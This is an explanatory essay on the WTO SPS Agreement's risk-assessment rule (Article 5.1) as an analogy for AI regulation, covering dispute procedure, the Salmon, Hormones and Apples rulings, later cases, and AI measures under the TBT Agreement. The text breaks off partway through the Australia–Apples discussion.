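# The WTO's risk assessment rule (SPS Article 5.1) as a model for AI restrictions

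## What Article 5.1 says and what it applies to

Article 5.1 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement) requires governments to base their food safety, animal health and plant health rules on an assessment of the risk. The agreement came into force in 1995, when the WTO was established. "Sanitary" here means human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" means plant health. SPS measures include bans on food additives, limits on pesticide residues, quarantines for imported cattle and fumigation requirements for timber.

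Article 5.1 interests people who write rules for AI because it requires a government to justify its restrictions but lets the government choose how safe the country must be. AI policy must also settle how much risk a society will accept and how much evidence it needs before it restricts a system. The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, so it can serve only as an analogy, but it is in daily use. According to Food Safety News' *Overall SPS notices up but EU submissions fall* (2026), WTO Members submitted 2,496 notifications about their SPS rules in 2025, 16 percent more than the year before. Whitworth's *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that the committee overseeing the agreement took up 78 food, animal and plant health issues at its November 2026 meeting.

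### How a WTO dispute runs

The WTO has more than 160 Members, nearly all of them states, with a few customs territories such as Hong Kong and the European Union. Only Members can bring cases, so an exporter with a grievance has to persuade its government to bring one.

A case starts with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, the complaining Member asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every Member sits, to set up a panel, normally of three people. The respondent can block the first request but not the second. For example, Brazil and the United States held consultations over additional US duties on September 25, 2026, and the United States objected to Brazil's first panel request on November 24 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). In an SPS case that turns on science, the panel should take advice from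 experts it chooses in consultation with the parties, under Article 11.2.

The panel's report binds the parties once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. As the USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) noted, the Body decides by "negative consensus", meaning that it adopts the report unless a party appeals first or every Member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A Member that loses must bring its measure into line or face retaliation, usually higher tariffs.

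Appeals used to go to the Appellate Body, whose seven members sat three to a case and ruled on questions of law. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* recounts how the Trump administration blocked new appointments as members' terms ran out, and how the Biden administration did not reverse this policy. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since December 11, 2019, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). A losing party can still file an appeal, but nobody can hear it, and the panel report stays unadopted. The United States filed such an appeal in February 2026 in a case about its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026).

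On November 24, 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 Members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations the Members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some Members have joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which lets them send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators. Reform talks in October also covered the option of making panel reports final.

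This matters for Article 5.1 because the Appellate Body issued the leading interpretations of the article, beginning with the Hormones dispute over beef, before it closed. A panel hearing an SPS case today can draw on those interpretations, but a respondent outside the interim arrangement could stop an adverse ruling from taking effect.

### The text and the two definitions

Article 5.1 is a single sentence that requires WTO members to ensure that their SPS measures are "based on an assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances ...". Members must also take into account "risk assessment techniques developed by the relevant international organizations".

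Paragraph 4 of Annex A gives two definitions of risk assessment. For pests and diseases, a Member evaluates "the likelihood of entry, establishment or spread" in its territory "according to the sanitary or phytosanitary measures which might be applied". It also evaluates "the associated potential biological and economic consequences". For food, drink and animal feed, it evaluates "the potential for adverse effects on human or animal health" from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms.

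The pest version is more demanding on its face. It uses the word "likelihood" where the food version uses "potential", and it requires an assessor to consider how the risk would change under each measure a government might take. It also covers economic consequences. Article 5.3 lists the economic factors for animal and plant risks: lost production or sales, the cost of control or eradication, and the relative cost-effectiveness of other ways to limit the risk. There is no such list for risks to human health.

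### The rules around it

Article 5.1 is a more specific form of the general duty in Article 2.2. Under Article 2.2, a Member may apply an SPS measure only as far as protection requires, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.2 lists what an assessor must take into account, starting with scientific evidence and including production processes, inspection and testing methods, the prevalence of particular pests, and ecological conditions.

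As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a Member adopt a provisional measure when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient. The measure must be based on "available pertinent information", which can include other Members' measures. The Member must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Articles 3.3, 5.5 and 5.6 also govern how strict a measure can be. The agreement steers Members towards the standards of international bodies it names, such as the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, and presumes that a measure conforming to such a standard is lawful. Article 3.3 lets a Member go further if it has a scientific justification or if its chosen level of protection requires it, subject to the rest of Article 5. In practice, the duty to produce a risk assessment therefore falls mainly on governments that want more protection than the international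 standard gives. Article 5.5 requires Members to avoid arbitrary differences in the protection they seek in different situations, where those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Article 5.6 forbids measures "more trade-restrictive than required". A footnote narrows this considerably by requiring a complainant to identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same protection and restricts trade significantly less.

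### Choosing the level, justifying the measure

The agreement distinguishes the level of protection a Member aims for from the measures it uses to achieve it. Annex A defines the appropriate level of protection as the level "deemed appropriate by the Member" adopting the measure, and notes that many governments call this the "acceptable level of risk". The definition sets no minimum or maximum, and a Member may aim for zero risk. Under Article 5.4, Members "should" take into account the objective of minimizing negative trade effects when they choose the level, but the only firm constraint on that choice is the consistency rule in Article 5.5.

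The measure is the means of achieving a Member's chosen level of protection, and other Members can challenge nearly everything about it, including whether a risk assessment exists, whether the assessment supports the measure, and whether a milder measure would be enough. Even before a dispute, Article 5.8 entitles an exporting Member to an explanation of a measure that may constrain its exports and is not based on an international standard.

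Raw-milk cheese, for example, can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium dangerous to pregnant women and the elderly. A country might decide to accept no listeriosis from cheese and ban every raw-milk variety. A cheese-exporting Member cannot win by arguing that zero is an unreasonable target. It can ask for the risk assessment, and may find that the assessment covers only soft cheeses, while the ban also covers hard cheeses aged for a year or more. It can propose batch testing, and will succeed under Article 5.6 if testing would meet the same zero target. It can also ask why the country tolerates *Listeria* in smoked salmon. The importing country keeps its target but may have to let the hard cheeses in.

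### Which WTO rules reach AI

Article 5.1 does not cover restrictions on AI. Annex A limits SPS measures to those that protect against pests, diseases that affect animals and plants or are carried by them, and additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed. A rule on what a language model may do, or on who may buy one, serves none of those purposes. If a border agency required AI-assisted scanning of fruit for insects, that would be an SPS measure only because it protects against pests.

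Other WTO agreements do apply to AI restrictions. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* points to the General Agreement on Trade in Services for AI supplied as a service. Under that agreement, a Member's duties to open its market depend on the commitments it has made, and about 60 percent of Members have made specific commitments on computer services. The general exceptions in the goods and services agreements can excuse a restriction that protects public morals or human life, provided it has a clear link to that aim and no less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. As of that report, no WTO dispute had directly addressed AI-specific regulation.

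For AI in goods, the main provision is Article 2.2 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers mandatory product requirements outside the SPS field. The article forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. Its open-ended list of objectives includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and human health or safety.

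The TBT Agreement demands less evidence. Its Article 2.2 lists available scientific and technical information as one relevant element in assessing those risks, along with related processing technology and the product's intended end use, but it does not require a government to base the regulation on a risk assessment. A government that bans a food without a risk assessment has broken Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, unless Article 5.7 covers the ban, even if the ban is sensible, but a government that bans an AI-equipped toy in the same way has not, for that reason alone, broken the TBT Agreement. The complaining Member would have to show that the ban restricts trade more than its purpose requires, usually by naming a milder rule that works as well. The TBT Committee, where Members discuss such rules, encourages better evidence but does not impose a duty like Article 5.1. The WTO's *Committee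 reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* says regulatory impact assessments play a critical role in making decisions transparent and evidence-based.

It is also uncertain whether AI laws are technical regulations. Under the Appellate Body's test, a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, lay down product characteristics, and be mandatory. In *From transparency to standards*, Azevedo (2025) finds strong grounds for thinking that the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the high-risk ones, qualifies. The argument is weakest on product characteristics, because the Act's risk classes depend largely on what a system is for, and the Appellate Body has required a sufficient nexus between rules on how a product is made and the product's characteristics. But a panel in a dispute between Malaysia and the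 EU over palm oil accepted that being "renewable" can be a characteristic of a fuel, and the same reasoning might make "high-risk" a characteristic of an AI system. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), a South Korean trade ministry official, raises the broader difficulty that the TBT Agreement presupposes tangible goods that stay the same, whereas AI is part good and part service and keeps changing.

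### AI rules in the TBT Committee

Governments have notified AI rules under the TBT Agreement without waiting to settle whether it covers them. The agreement requires Members to notify draft regulations that may significantly affect trade and depart from international standards, and a Member that doubts its measure is covered loses little by notifying anyway. The EU notified its draft AI Act on November 11, 2021. Its stated objectives were consumer protection and the prevention of deceptive practices, human health or safety, quality requirements, and harmonization.

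China questioned the draft in March 2022 through a "specific trade concern", the Committee's procedure for challenging another Member's rule without litigation. It called the definition of AI systems too broad and asked the EU to remove market surveillance authorities' power to see source code. The EU replied that its definition was technology-neutral and based on the OECD's, and that authorities would get source code only on a reasoned request, where they needed it to check a high-risk system. From November 2022 China also pressed the EU on conformity assessment and the proportionality of penalties. In Azevedo's account, these exchanges were about the law's scope and burden. An SPS challenge would probably have begun by asking for the evidence behind the risk classes, which China does not appear to have done.

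Estimates of how often this happens differ. Azevedo estimates that by June 2025 Members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products, from drones to medical software, and had raised about 50 trade concerns over them. Azevedo sorted 3,859 search results by hand to get these numbers and warns that they may be imprecise. The announcement of the *World Trade Report 2025*, carried by eTrade for all, counts 80 trade concerns focused on AI alone, more than Azevedo's total for all digital products. The report describes TBT notifications that explicitly address AI as "still limited", so the 80 probably reflects a broad definition of AI or includes concerns raised in other WTO committees.

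Members use the procedure often. The Committee discussed 79 trade concerns of all kinds at its 100th meeting, in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Azevedo read the Committee's minutes and found that Members ask important questions about digital rules but seldom examine the merits in depth. Azevedo also found that they settle many concerns bilaterally, which leaves little public record of the outcome.

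## What counts as a risk assessment

The leading case is Australia–Salmon, which the Appellate Body decided in October 1998. Australia defended its ban on Canadian salmon with a long risk report, but lost because the report did not qualify as a risk assessment.

### Australia's ban on Canadian salmon

Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon in 1975, mainly to keep foreign fish diseases away from its trout. None of the diseases was a concern for human health. By the 1990s Australia also had salmon farms to protect, mostly in Tasmania. Their output had grown from about 20 tons in 1986–87 to 6,192 tons in 1994–95. Canada exported more than 50,000 tons of fresh and frozen salmon in 1996 and wanted access to the Australian market.

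After talks in 1994, Australia agreed to write an import risk analysis. Because the task was complex, it started with one product, wild, ocean-caught Pacific salmon, which made up 58 percent of Canada's exports of uncooked salmon. The WTO panel report *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (June 1998) describes three versions of the analysis. In the first draft, of May 1995, Australian officials noted that there was no evidence that fish sold for eating had spread disease, despite a large trade between continents. They listed the events that would all have to happen for a foreign disease to take hold, judged the risk too small to justify the ban, and recommended admitting headless, gutted fish under certain conditions. The second draft, of May 1996, set out options without choosing between them.

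The Final Report of December 1996 covered 24 diseases and recommended keeping the ban. Officials still thought it improbable that a disease would establish itself, but they warned that up to 20 foreign disease agents might be present in the fish, that any that took hold would almost certainly be impossible to eradicate, and that the damage could threaten fish farming and recreational fishing. Rodgers, one of the panel's scientific advisers, found the 1995 draft more useful because the officials had evaluated the data there and concluded that the risk was negligible. Rodgers thought the final version gave more weight to the unknowns.

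The panel ruled for Canada, but it mistakenly treated a heat-treatment rule for smoked salmon as the measure in dispute and only assumed that the 1996 report was a risk assessment. The Appellate Body reversed this part of the ruling and decided the question itself, using the panel's findings of fact. Australia had no assessment for the other four kinds of Canadian salmon and did not appeal the ruling on those.

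### The three-part test

On page 73 of its own report, the WTO's *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (October 1998), the Appellate Body set out what an assessment of a pest or disease risk must do:

1. identify the diseases the government wants to keep out, and the biological and economic consequences if they arrive;
2. evaluate the likelihood that they will enter, establish themselves or spread, along with those consequences;
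3. evaluate that likelihood under the different measures the government might apply.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second and third parts of the test differ. Suppose that one imported salmon in 1,000 carries a disease, that scraps from one in 100 diseased salmon end up in a river, and that one in 100 of those cases leads to the infection of a living fish. The likelihood of an infection is then one in ten million per imported fish. If gutting the salmon before export removes nine-tenths of the disease, the likelihood falls to one in 100 million. For the second part, the assessor needs the one-in-ten-million figure. For the third, the assessor also needs the figure with gutting and a figure for each other measure under consideration. The Appellate Body accepted (page 74) that an assessor may express likelihood in words instead of numbers.

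Australia passed the first part, because its officials had named the diseases and described the damage, but it failed the second. The panel had found elements of probability for some of the diseases and only vague statements that harm was possible in other places, and had accepted this. The Appellate Body rejected it, saying that the treaty calls for "the evaluation of the likelihood" and that "some" evaluation is not enough (pages 74 to 77). Wooldridge, another of the advisers, had told the panel that the report covered only whether infection was possible, not how probable it was.

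Australia failed the third part for a similar reason. Its officials had considered many ways to reduce the risk, including limits on where the fish came from, product testing, heating and certification. They gave some idea of how most of these would affect individual diseases, but never properly compared how far the main policy options would reduce the overall risk (pages 77 to 79). Since Australia had offered no other assessment, the ban broke Article 5.1 and, by implication, Article 2.2.

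The Appellate Body read Article 5.1 strictly. The panel had criticized the 1996 report for being vague "on occasions", and the Appellate Body rejected the whole report on that basis. It also refused to accept gaps in knowledge as an excuse (page 77). The result seems less harsh in light of the 1995 draft, which shows that Australian officials could work through the chain of events when they tried. Australia completed a new analysis in 1999 and admitted Canadian salmon under conditions.

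Later cases added to the test. Japan–Apples (2003) concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Japan had assessed the risk from a range of host plants together, but the Appellate Body required an evaluation specific to apple fruit, the product Japan was restricting. It also faulted Japan for considering only the measures it already had in place. In 2022 a WTO panel ruled against Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados, meant to keep out a disease called sunblotch. Costa Rica's assessment had not taken into account the available scientific evidence, how common the disease was, or the potential loss of production and sales.

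A government can rely on a risk assessment by another WTO Member or an international organization instead of conducting its own. The Appellate Body said this in the Hormones case, which concerned the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef.

### What kind of risk counts

The three-part test applies to pests and diseases. For food risks, the treaty uses "potential" instead of "likelihood", and the Appellate Body treats the difference as important. In the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), it criticized the panel for using "probability" as a synonym for "potential", reasoning that "potential" means something is possible, while "probability" implies a higher threshold. In Australia–Salmon, it read "likelihood" as probability and rejected the European Communities' argument that the two definitions require the same thing. A government therefore has to show less to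 restrict a food additive than to restrict a fish because of its diseases.

A "possible" risk must still be ascertainable, not merely conceivable. Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, and the Appellate Body agreed with the Hormones panel that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk governments must assess under Article 5.1. The Appellate Body asked how a government could know or demonstrate that a risk exists if nobody can ascertain it.

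An ascertainable risk can be very small. One scientist told the Hormones panel that the risk was between zero and one in a million, and the panel dismissed this as not a "scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body said that nothing in the agreement supported a minimum size of risk, if that was what the panel meant to set. It also rejected the panel's attempt to confine assessment to what laboratory methods can measure. It said that the risk that matters is the risk to people "in the real world where people live and work and die", and that some of the factors in Article 5.2, such as inspection methods, may not lend themselves to laboratory study.

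The salmon panel had said that an assessment used to support an import ban cannot be "premised on" zero risk, because almost every import carries some remote possibility of harm and every ban would then pass. The European Communities worried that this would stop Members from aiming for zero risk. The Appellate Body answered that they may, because choosing a level of protection is separate from evaluating a risk (pages 74 and 75).

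A country that tolerates no risk can therefore act on a one-in-a-million chance of disease if it has properly evaluated that chance, although it must still satisfy the agreement's other rules. It cannot skip the evaluation just because the chance is not zero. With a better report, Australia's ban might have satisfied Article 5.1 even with the same very cautious target. Australia would still have lost under Article 5.5, because it let in bait herring and live ornamental fish, which carried comparable disease risks.

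### When there is too little evidence

When the research needed for an assessment does not exist, a government can adopt a provisional measure under the exception in Article 5.7. In Japan–Agricultural Products II (1999), the Appellate Body held that the government must meet four conditions: the evidence is insufficient, the measure is based on the pertinent information available, the government seeks the missing information, and it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

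Japan failed on the last two. To keep out the codling moth, a pest of fruit and nuts, it required exporters to show separately for each variety of a fruit that fumigation worked. The information Japan had gathered did not address whether differences between varieties affected how well fumigation worked. Japan also had not reviewed the rule in the four years since the SPS Agreement came into force, although the Appellate Body thought the missing information would be relatively easy to collect. The reasonable period for a review depends on the case, including how hard the information is to get.

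The first condition caused more argument, because "insufficient evidence" sounds like another name for scientific uncertainty. In Japan–Apples, Japan required American apples to come from orchards that were free of fire blight and surrounded by a buffer zone, and argued that Article 5.7 covered the remaining uncertainty about the disease. The Appellate Body held that insufficient evidence and uncertainty are not interchangeable. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment, whether quantitative or qualitative. Scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years and had plenty of evidence on whether apples spread it, so Japan's doubts about what that evidence showed did not make it insufficient.

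A large number of studies does not rule out Article 5.7. The Appellate Body accepted in the same case that a fair amount of evidence can still be insufficient if it has not led to reliable conclusions. In 2008, in a later round of the Hormones dispute, it added that new findings can make the evidence insufficient even after scientists have assessed a risk. The panel had wanted a "critical mass" of new evidence, which the Appellate Body thought too inflexible.

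These rulings leave some room for caution, but few governments have managed to use it. When six EU countries defended their bans on genetically modified crops and foods as provisional, a WTO panel concluded in 2006 that the evidence must have been sufficient for a risk assessment, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products.

### Panama's bans on Costa Rican produce

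Panama is a more recent example. In 2019 and 2020 it stopped imports of several Costa Rican farm products, and in December 2024 a WTO panel ruled against it. The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024) reports that Panama defended its restrictions on strawberries, pineapples, bananas and plantains as provisional measures, on the ground that the scientific evidence was insufficient. The panel rejected the defence for all of them. (The dispute also covered meat and dairy products, where the main issue was how Panama approved processing plants.)

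Panama's 2025 notice of appeal in the WTO dispute *Panama – Measures Concerning the Importation of Certain Products from Costa Rica* shows that the defence failed for different reasons on different products. On bananas and plantains, Panama said it was guarding against Foc TR4, a soil fungus that kills banana plants. The panel concluded from what Panama had told Costa Rica at the time that the measure was aimed at unspecified plant-health risks. It then found that Panama had not acted in a situation of insufficient evidence, so the defence's first condition was not met. Panama argues that the panel tested the evidence against the wrong risk. If the panel read the correspondence correctly, however, Panama caused the problem itself, because a government can hardly show that evidence about a risk is lacking without saying which risk it means.

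Panama failed the second condition on strawberries. According to Costa Rica's request for a panel (WTO, *Panama – Measures Concerning the Importation of Certain Products from Costa Rica*, 2021), Panama imposed the ban over alleged residues of oxamyl, a pesticide, in two shipments. The panel treated two Codex guidelines as "pertinent information" and found that the ban was not based on them. Panama objects that general guidelines cannot be pertinent if they do not address the specific risk. This objection is reasonable, because the panel's reading could oblige a government facing a new hazard to follow generic guidance written without that hazard in mind.

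Nobody has ruled on these arguments, because Panama appealed on January 24, 2025 to the Appellate Body, which still has no members. In August 2026 Costa Rica proposed sending the appeal to WTO arbitration, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Costa Rica envió a Panamá una propuesta para solucionar disputa comercial* (2026). A week later, La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Salida al conflicto comercial?* (2026) reported that Panama said it was studying the proposal. The two countries were still in dispute at the end of October, and Panama's president had by then suspended a plan to sell electricity to Costa Rica, according to Newsroom Panama's *Trade Dispute Between Panama and Costa Rica* (2026).

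### Mexico's genetically engineered corn

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) copies the rule in Article 5.1, and its Article 9.6.7 also requires a government to document its risk assessment and give the other two countries an opportunity to comment. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas and ordered its agencies to phase it out in animal feed and other food uses. The United States challenged both measures, and on December 20, 2024 a USMCA panel found seven breaches of the agreement (*Mexico — Measures Concerning Genetically Engineered Corn*, 2024).

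Mexico offered as its risk assessment a dossier from 2020 and a database of scientific material. *Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity* (Treat, 2025) quotes the panel's description of the dossier as "essentially a high-level summary of a select subset of materials". Mexico had not explained how it collected or assessed the material. It had not identified the hazard, estimated people's exposure to genetically engineered corn, or characterized the resulting risk. It had not explained why the studies it had earlier relied on to approve such corn were no longer good enough. It also had not given the United States and Canada a chance to comment.

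The lack of an assessment hurt Mexico on other points too. The USMCA, like the SPS Agreement, allows restrictions only as far as protection requires, and the panel said that Mexico could not tailor its measures properly without an assessment to show what was needed. Mexico also argued that the phase-out was provisional, but the panel found nothing in the decree to indicate that. The panel did accept that Mexico could aim for zero risk and that its concerns were genuine, and it suggested that Mexico pursue those concerns through a proper risk assessment.

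The USMCA has no appeal stage. Mexico declared both measures ineffective on February 6, 2025, 48 days after the ruling, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025). The ruling may not have been the only reason. Treat notes that Mexico was under enormous pressure on trade at the time.

Treat wrote the critique for the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy group that had filed comments supporting Mexico. One of its objections is that the science behind the ruling is questionable. Mexico wanted to stop engineered genes from spreading into its native corn. The panel answered that ordinary hybrid corn also crosses with native varieties, and that Mexico had not shown engineered genes to be worse. Treat concedes that there was no clear response to this argument, and that Mexico could have tried to answer it with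 a rigorous assessment.

Treat also sees a danger in the panel's finding that the measures broke a separate rule against import restrictions. If any ban on a product breaks that rule, even a ban backed by an excellent risk assessment might fail. The danger is smaller at the WTO because, under Article 2.4 of the SPS Agreement, a measure that complies with the agreement is presumed to comply with the WTO's general rules on trade in goods.

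Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand legal scholar whose analysis Treat cites, focused on the USMCA's exception for measures a government "deems necessary" to fulfil its legal obligations to Indigenous peoples. Mexico had invoked the exception and lost. Kelsey criticizes the text for not making clear how much a government may judge for itself, or what a panel may review.

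## When a measure is "based on" the assessment, and the place of minority opinion

Australia lost the Salmon case because its report was not a proper risk assessment. In the Hormones case, the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, had risk assessments, but they did not support its ban. The Appellate Body therefore had to decide in 1998 what "based on" means and whether a government can side with a minority of scientists.

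### The ban on hormone-treated beef

The dispute concerned six hormones that make cattle grow faster. Three occur naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). In 1981 the EC banned hormones in farm animals, but it let member states keep allowing five of the six for growth promotion while it studied them. It ended that exception in 1988. The ban applied to both European and imported meat, and the United States and Canada challenged it.

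The WTO's Hormones report lists the science the EC relied on, including the Lamming Report, which the EC's scientific committees used in 1982, and two reports by JECFA, the expert committee whose evaluations underlie the Codex standards on hormones. The EC also cited 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the proceedings of two conferences, several journal articles, and the opinions of seven scientists in its own delegation.

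The panel assumed that the Lamming and JECFA reports were valid risk assessments. But the reports concluded that the hormones were safe for growth promotion if farmers followed good practice. Neither the panel nor the Appellate Body found that this conclusion supported an import ban.

### Two rejected readings and a rational relationship

The panel thought Article 5.1 included a procedural requirement that officials show they had actually taken an assessment into account when they adopted or kept the ban. The EC had no evidence of this, and the preambles to its directives did not mention the studies. The Appellate Body found no basis for the requirement in the text (paragraphs 188 to 191). Officials can take a study into account and then reject it entirely. The Appellate Body said "based on" refers to an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, which a tribunal can observe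 whatever the officials had in mind. A government may therefore rely on someone else's assessment. The panel's test could also have excluded good evidence, especially for the many rules older than the WTO.

A pesticide ban satisfies Article 5.1 if a sound risk assessment supports it, even if the minister imposed the ban to win votes and never opened the scientific file. If the assessment does not support the ban, it fails, even if the minister spent a month studying the file.

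The panel also compared the scientific conclusions implicit in the ban with those in the studies, and required the two to match. The Appellate Body called the comparison useful but said it could not be the whole test. It held that the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, that is, reasonably support it, and called this a "rational relationship" (paragraph 193).

A measure can be "based on" an assessment without matching it exactly. An assessment that finds a small risk of food poisoning from a cheese might support a warning label in one country and a ban in another, if the second country has chosen a stricter level of protection. It could not support either measure if it found no risk.

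### When a government may follow the minority

In paragraph 194 the Appellate Body said that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion and may set out both mainstream and divergent views. Disagreement among qualified scientists who have investigated the issue may itself indicate uncertainty, as may a roughly equal split of opinion. The Appellate Body observed that most governments usually act on mainstream opinion, but that "equally responsible and representative governments" may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources".

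Acting on such a minority opinion does not by itself show that the rational relationship is missing. The Appellate Body added that this is especially so where the risk is life-threatening and is perceived as a clear and imminent threat to public health. A grave danger therefore strengthens the case for following a minority, but the word "especially" suggests that it is not required. A measure against a grave danger can still fail, because a tribunal must decide each case on everything that bears rationally on the possible harm. The Appellate Body did not say how much extra weight a life-threatening risk carries.

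The EC had one divergent opinion that put a number on the risk. Dr Lucier, one of the scientists at the panel's February 1997 expert meeting, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. He attributed perhaps several thousand of those cases to oestrogens from all sources outside the body, and one to eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens, if farmers used the hormones as prescribed.

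The Appellate Body observed in a footnote that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 people in the EU could get cancer this way. It had multiplied one in a million by the EU's whole 1995 population of 371 million, but Lucier's estimate was for women. If half the population was female, the figure is about 185, spread over the lifetimes of women then alive. The correction makes no legal difference, since Article 5.1 sets no minimum size of risk.

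Lucier's opinion failed because it did not purport to come from studies that Lucier had carried out or supervised on hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The studies that did address those residues had reached the opposite conclusion, and the Appellate Body held that a single divergent opinion was not enough to overturn them (paragraph 198).

That reasoning is questionable, because scientists often estimate risks from other people's data, and paragraph 194 requires only that they have "investigated the particular issue at hand". The Appellate Body did not say whether a careful analysis of published studies would have been enough. Lucier's remarks at a meeting were a poor test of this point, because they gave little indication of how Lucier had reached the estimate.

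### The right hormone in the right food

The EC put more weight on the IARC monographs and the individual scientists' articles. The Appellate Body accepted that these showed "a general risk of cancer" from the hormones but found them not specific enough (paragraphs 199 to 201). They covered whole categories of hormones, or the hormones in general, and did not evaluate the residues that remain in meat after farmers use the hormones to fatten cattle. The panel's advisers also said that JECFA had already taken the IARC data into account, so the monographs did not contradict its finding of safety.

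The EC had almost no evidence on MGA. It argued that MGA imitates progesterone, which the monographs covered, but it had no study showing how closely the two are related or what MGA residues in meat do to people. The United States and Canada knew of assessments of MGA but declined to submit them because the material was confidential. The EC complained about this on appeal and still lost, because the panel had no risk assessment for MGA before it. A government can therefore lose for lack of an assessment even when its opponents withhold relevant data. This seems hard on the EC, although it could have commissioned its own research.

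### Misuse and weak enforcement

Nearly all the safety findings assumed good veterinary practice. The EC argued that some farmers would give the wrong doses or otherwise break the rules, and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel called this a matter for "risk management", the stage when officials decide what to do about a risk, and excluded it from risk assessment.

The Appellate Body disagreed (paragraphs 205 and 206). The term "risk management" does not appear in the SPS Agreement, and Article 5.2 requires assessors to consider inspection, sampling and testing methods. A substance that is safe when people follow the instructions may be unsafe when they do not. Assessors need not examine misuse in every case, but a tribunal cannot exclude it from risk assessment in advance.

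The EC won this point but had not adequately assessed the risks from misuse and control problems (paragraphs 207 and 208). A European Parliament inquiry into the meat sector led to a report in 1989, but the EC did not give the panel the original studies and evidence. A paper at a 1995 conference set out a theoretical framework for analysing misuse and control problems together, but it did not investigate what was happening on farms in exporting countries or at European borders. The Appellate Body called the paper at best the beginning of an assessment, and upheld the finding that the ban broke Article 5.1.

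### How closely a panel may look

After this defeat the EC commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee on veterinary measures issued opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002. In 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that kept the ban on oestradiol-17β permanently and banned the other five hormones provisionally. The United States and Canada had suspended trade concessions in retaliation, and they refused to lift the suspension. The EC brought a case against them, which led to the WTO Appellate Body's report in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008).

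This time the EC had evidence on misuse. Its scientists reported that misplaced implants, unapproved uses and wrong doses could raise oestradiol levels in meat to between two and several hundred times those in untreated cattle. The panel dismissed this evidence without examining it, and the Appellate Body held that this was an error.

The Appellate Body kept the specificity requirement but made it easier to meet. The EC had to evaluate whether residues in treated meat could contribute to harm. It did not have to distinguish the residues' effect from the effect of hormones from other sources, or to test the residues on people, which would be unethical.

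The larger issue was the standard of review. WTO rules require a panel to make an "objective assessment" of the facts, which the Appellate Body has placed between redoing a government's work and deferring to it completely. The EC wanted panels to ask only whether a measure had a reasonable scientific basis. The Appellate Body did not adopt that standard, but it held that a panel must not decide whether the assessment is correct. The panel should instead:

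1. identify the scientific basis of the measure, which may be a minority view;
2. verify that this science comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough for the relevant scientific community to consider it legitimate, even if most scientists disagree with it;
3. check that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence supports its conclusions;
4. determine whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

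The 2008 panel had instead surveyed six experts and followed the majority, or whichever view it found most specific and best supported. Much of the argument was over whether oestradiol-17β damages genes and whether it is harmless below some dose. The EC said that its scientists could not identify a safe threshold. Dr Cogliano, one of the experts, told the panel that the evidence had not demonstrated either side's position on the threshold, and that each was an assumption used to interpret the data. The panel quoted this but did not pursue it. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have asked whether the testimony showed that some scientists accepted the EC's position.

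The Appellate Body reversed the panel's ruling, partly for this reason and partly because the panel had relied improperly on two of the experts. The EC therefore won a better test for minority science. But because the facts were so contested, the Appellate Body made no finding on whether the permanent ban complied with Article 5.1.

### Australia's apple numbers

Two years later Australia tried to extend this deference from scientific evidence to officials' own estimates. It had kept out New Zealand apples since the 1920s, when fire blight reached Auckland. In 2006 its officials finished a risk analysis under which the apples could enter only if strict conditions were met. *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)* (Schropp 2012) describes how they calculated the risk. They expected about 150 million apples a year and estimated that 3.9 percent, or 5.85 million,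 would carry fire blight. They put the chance that one of these would infect a plant it came near at between zero and one in a million, treating every value in that range as equally likely.

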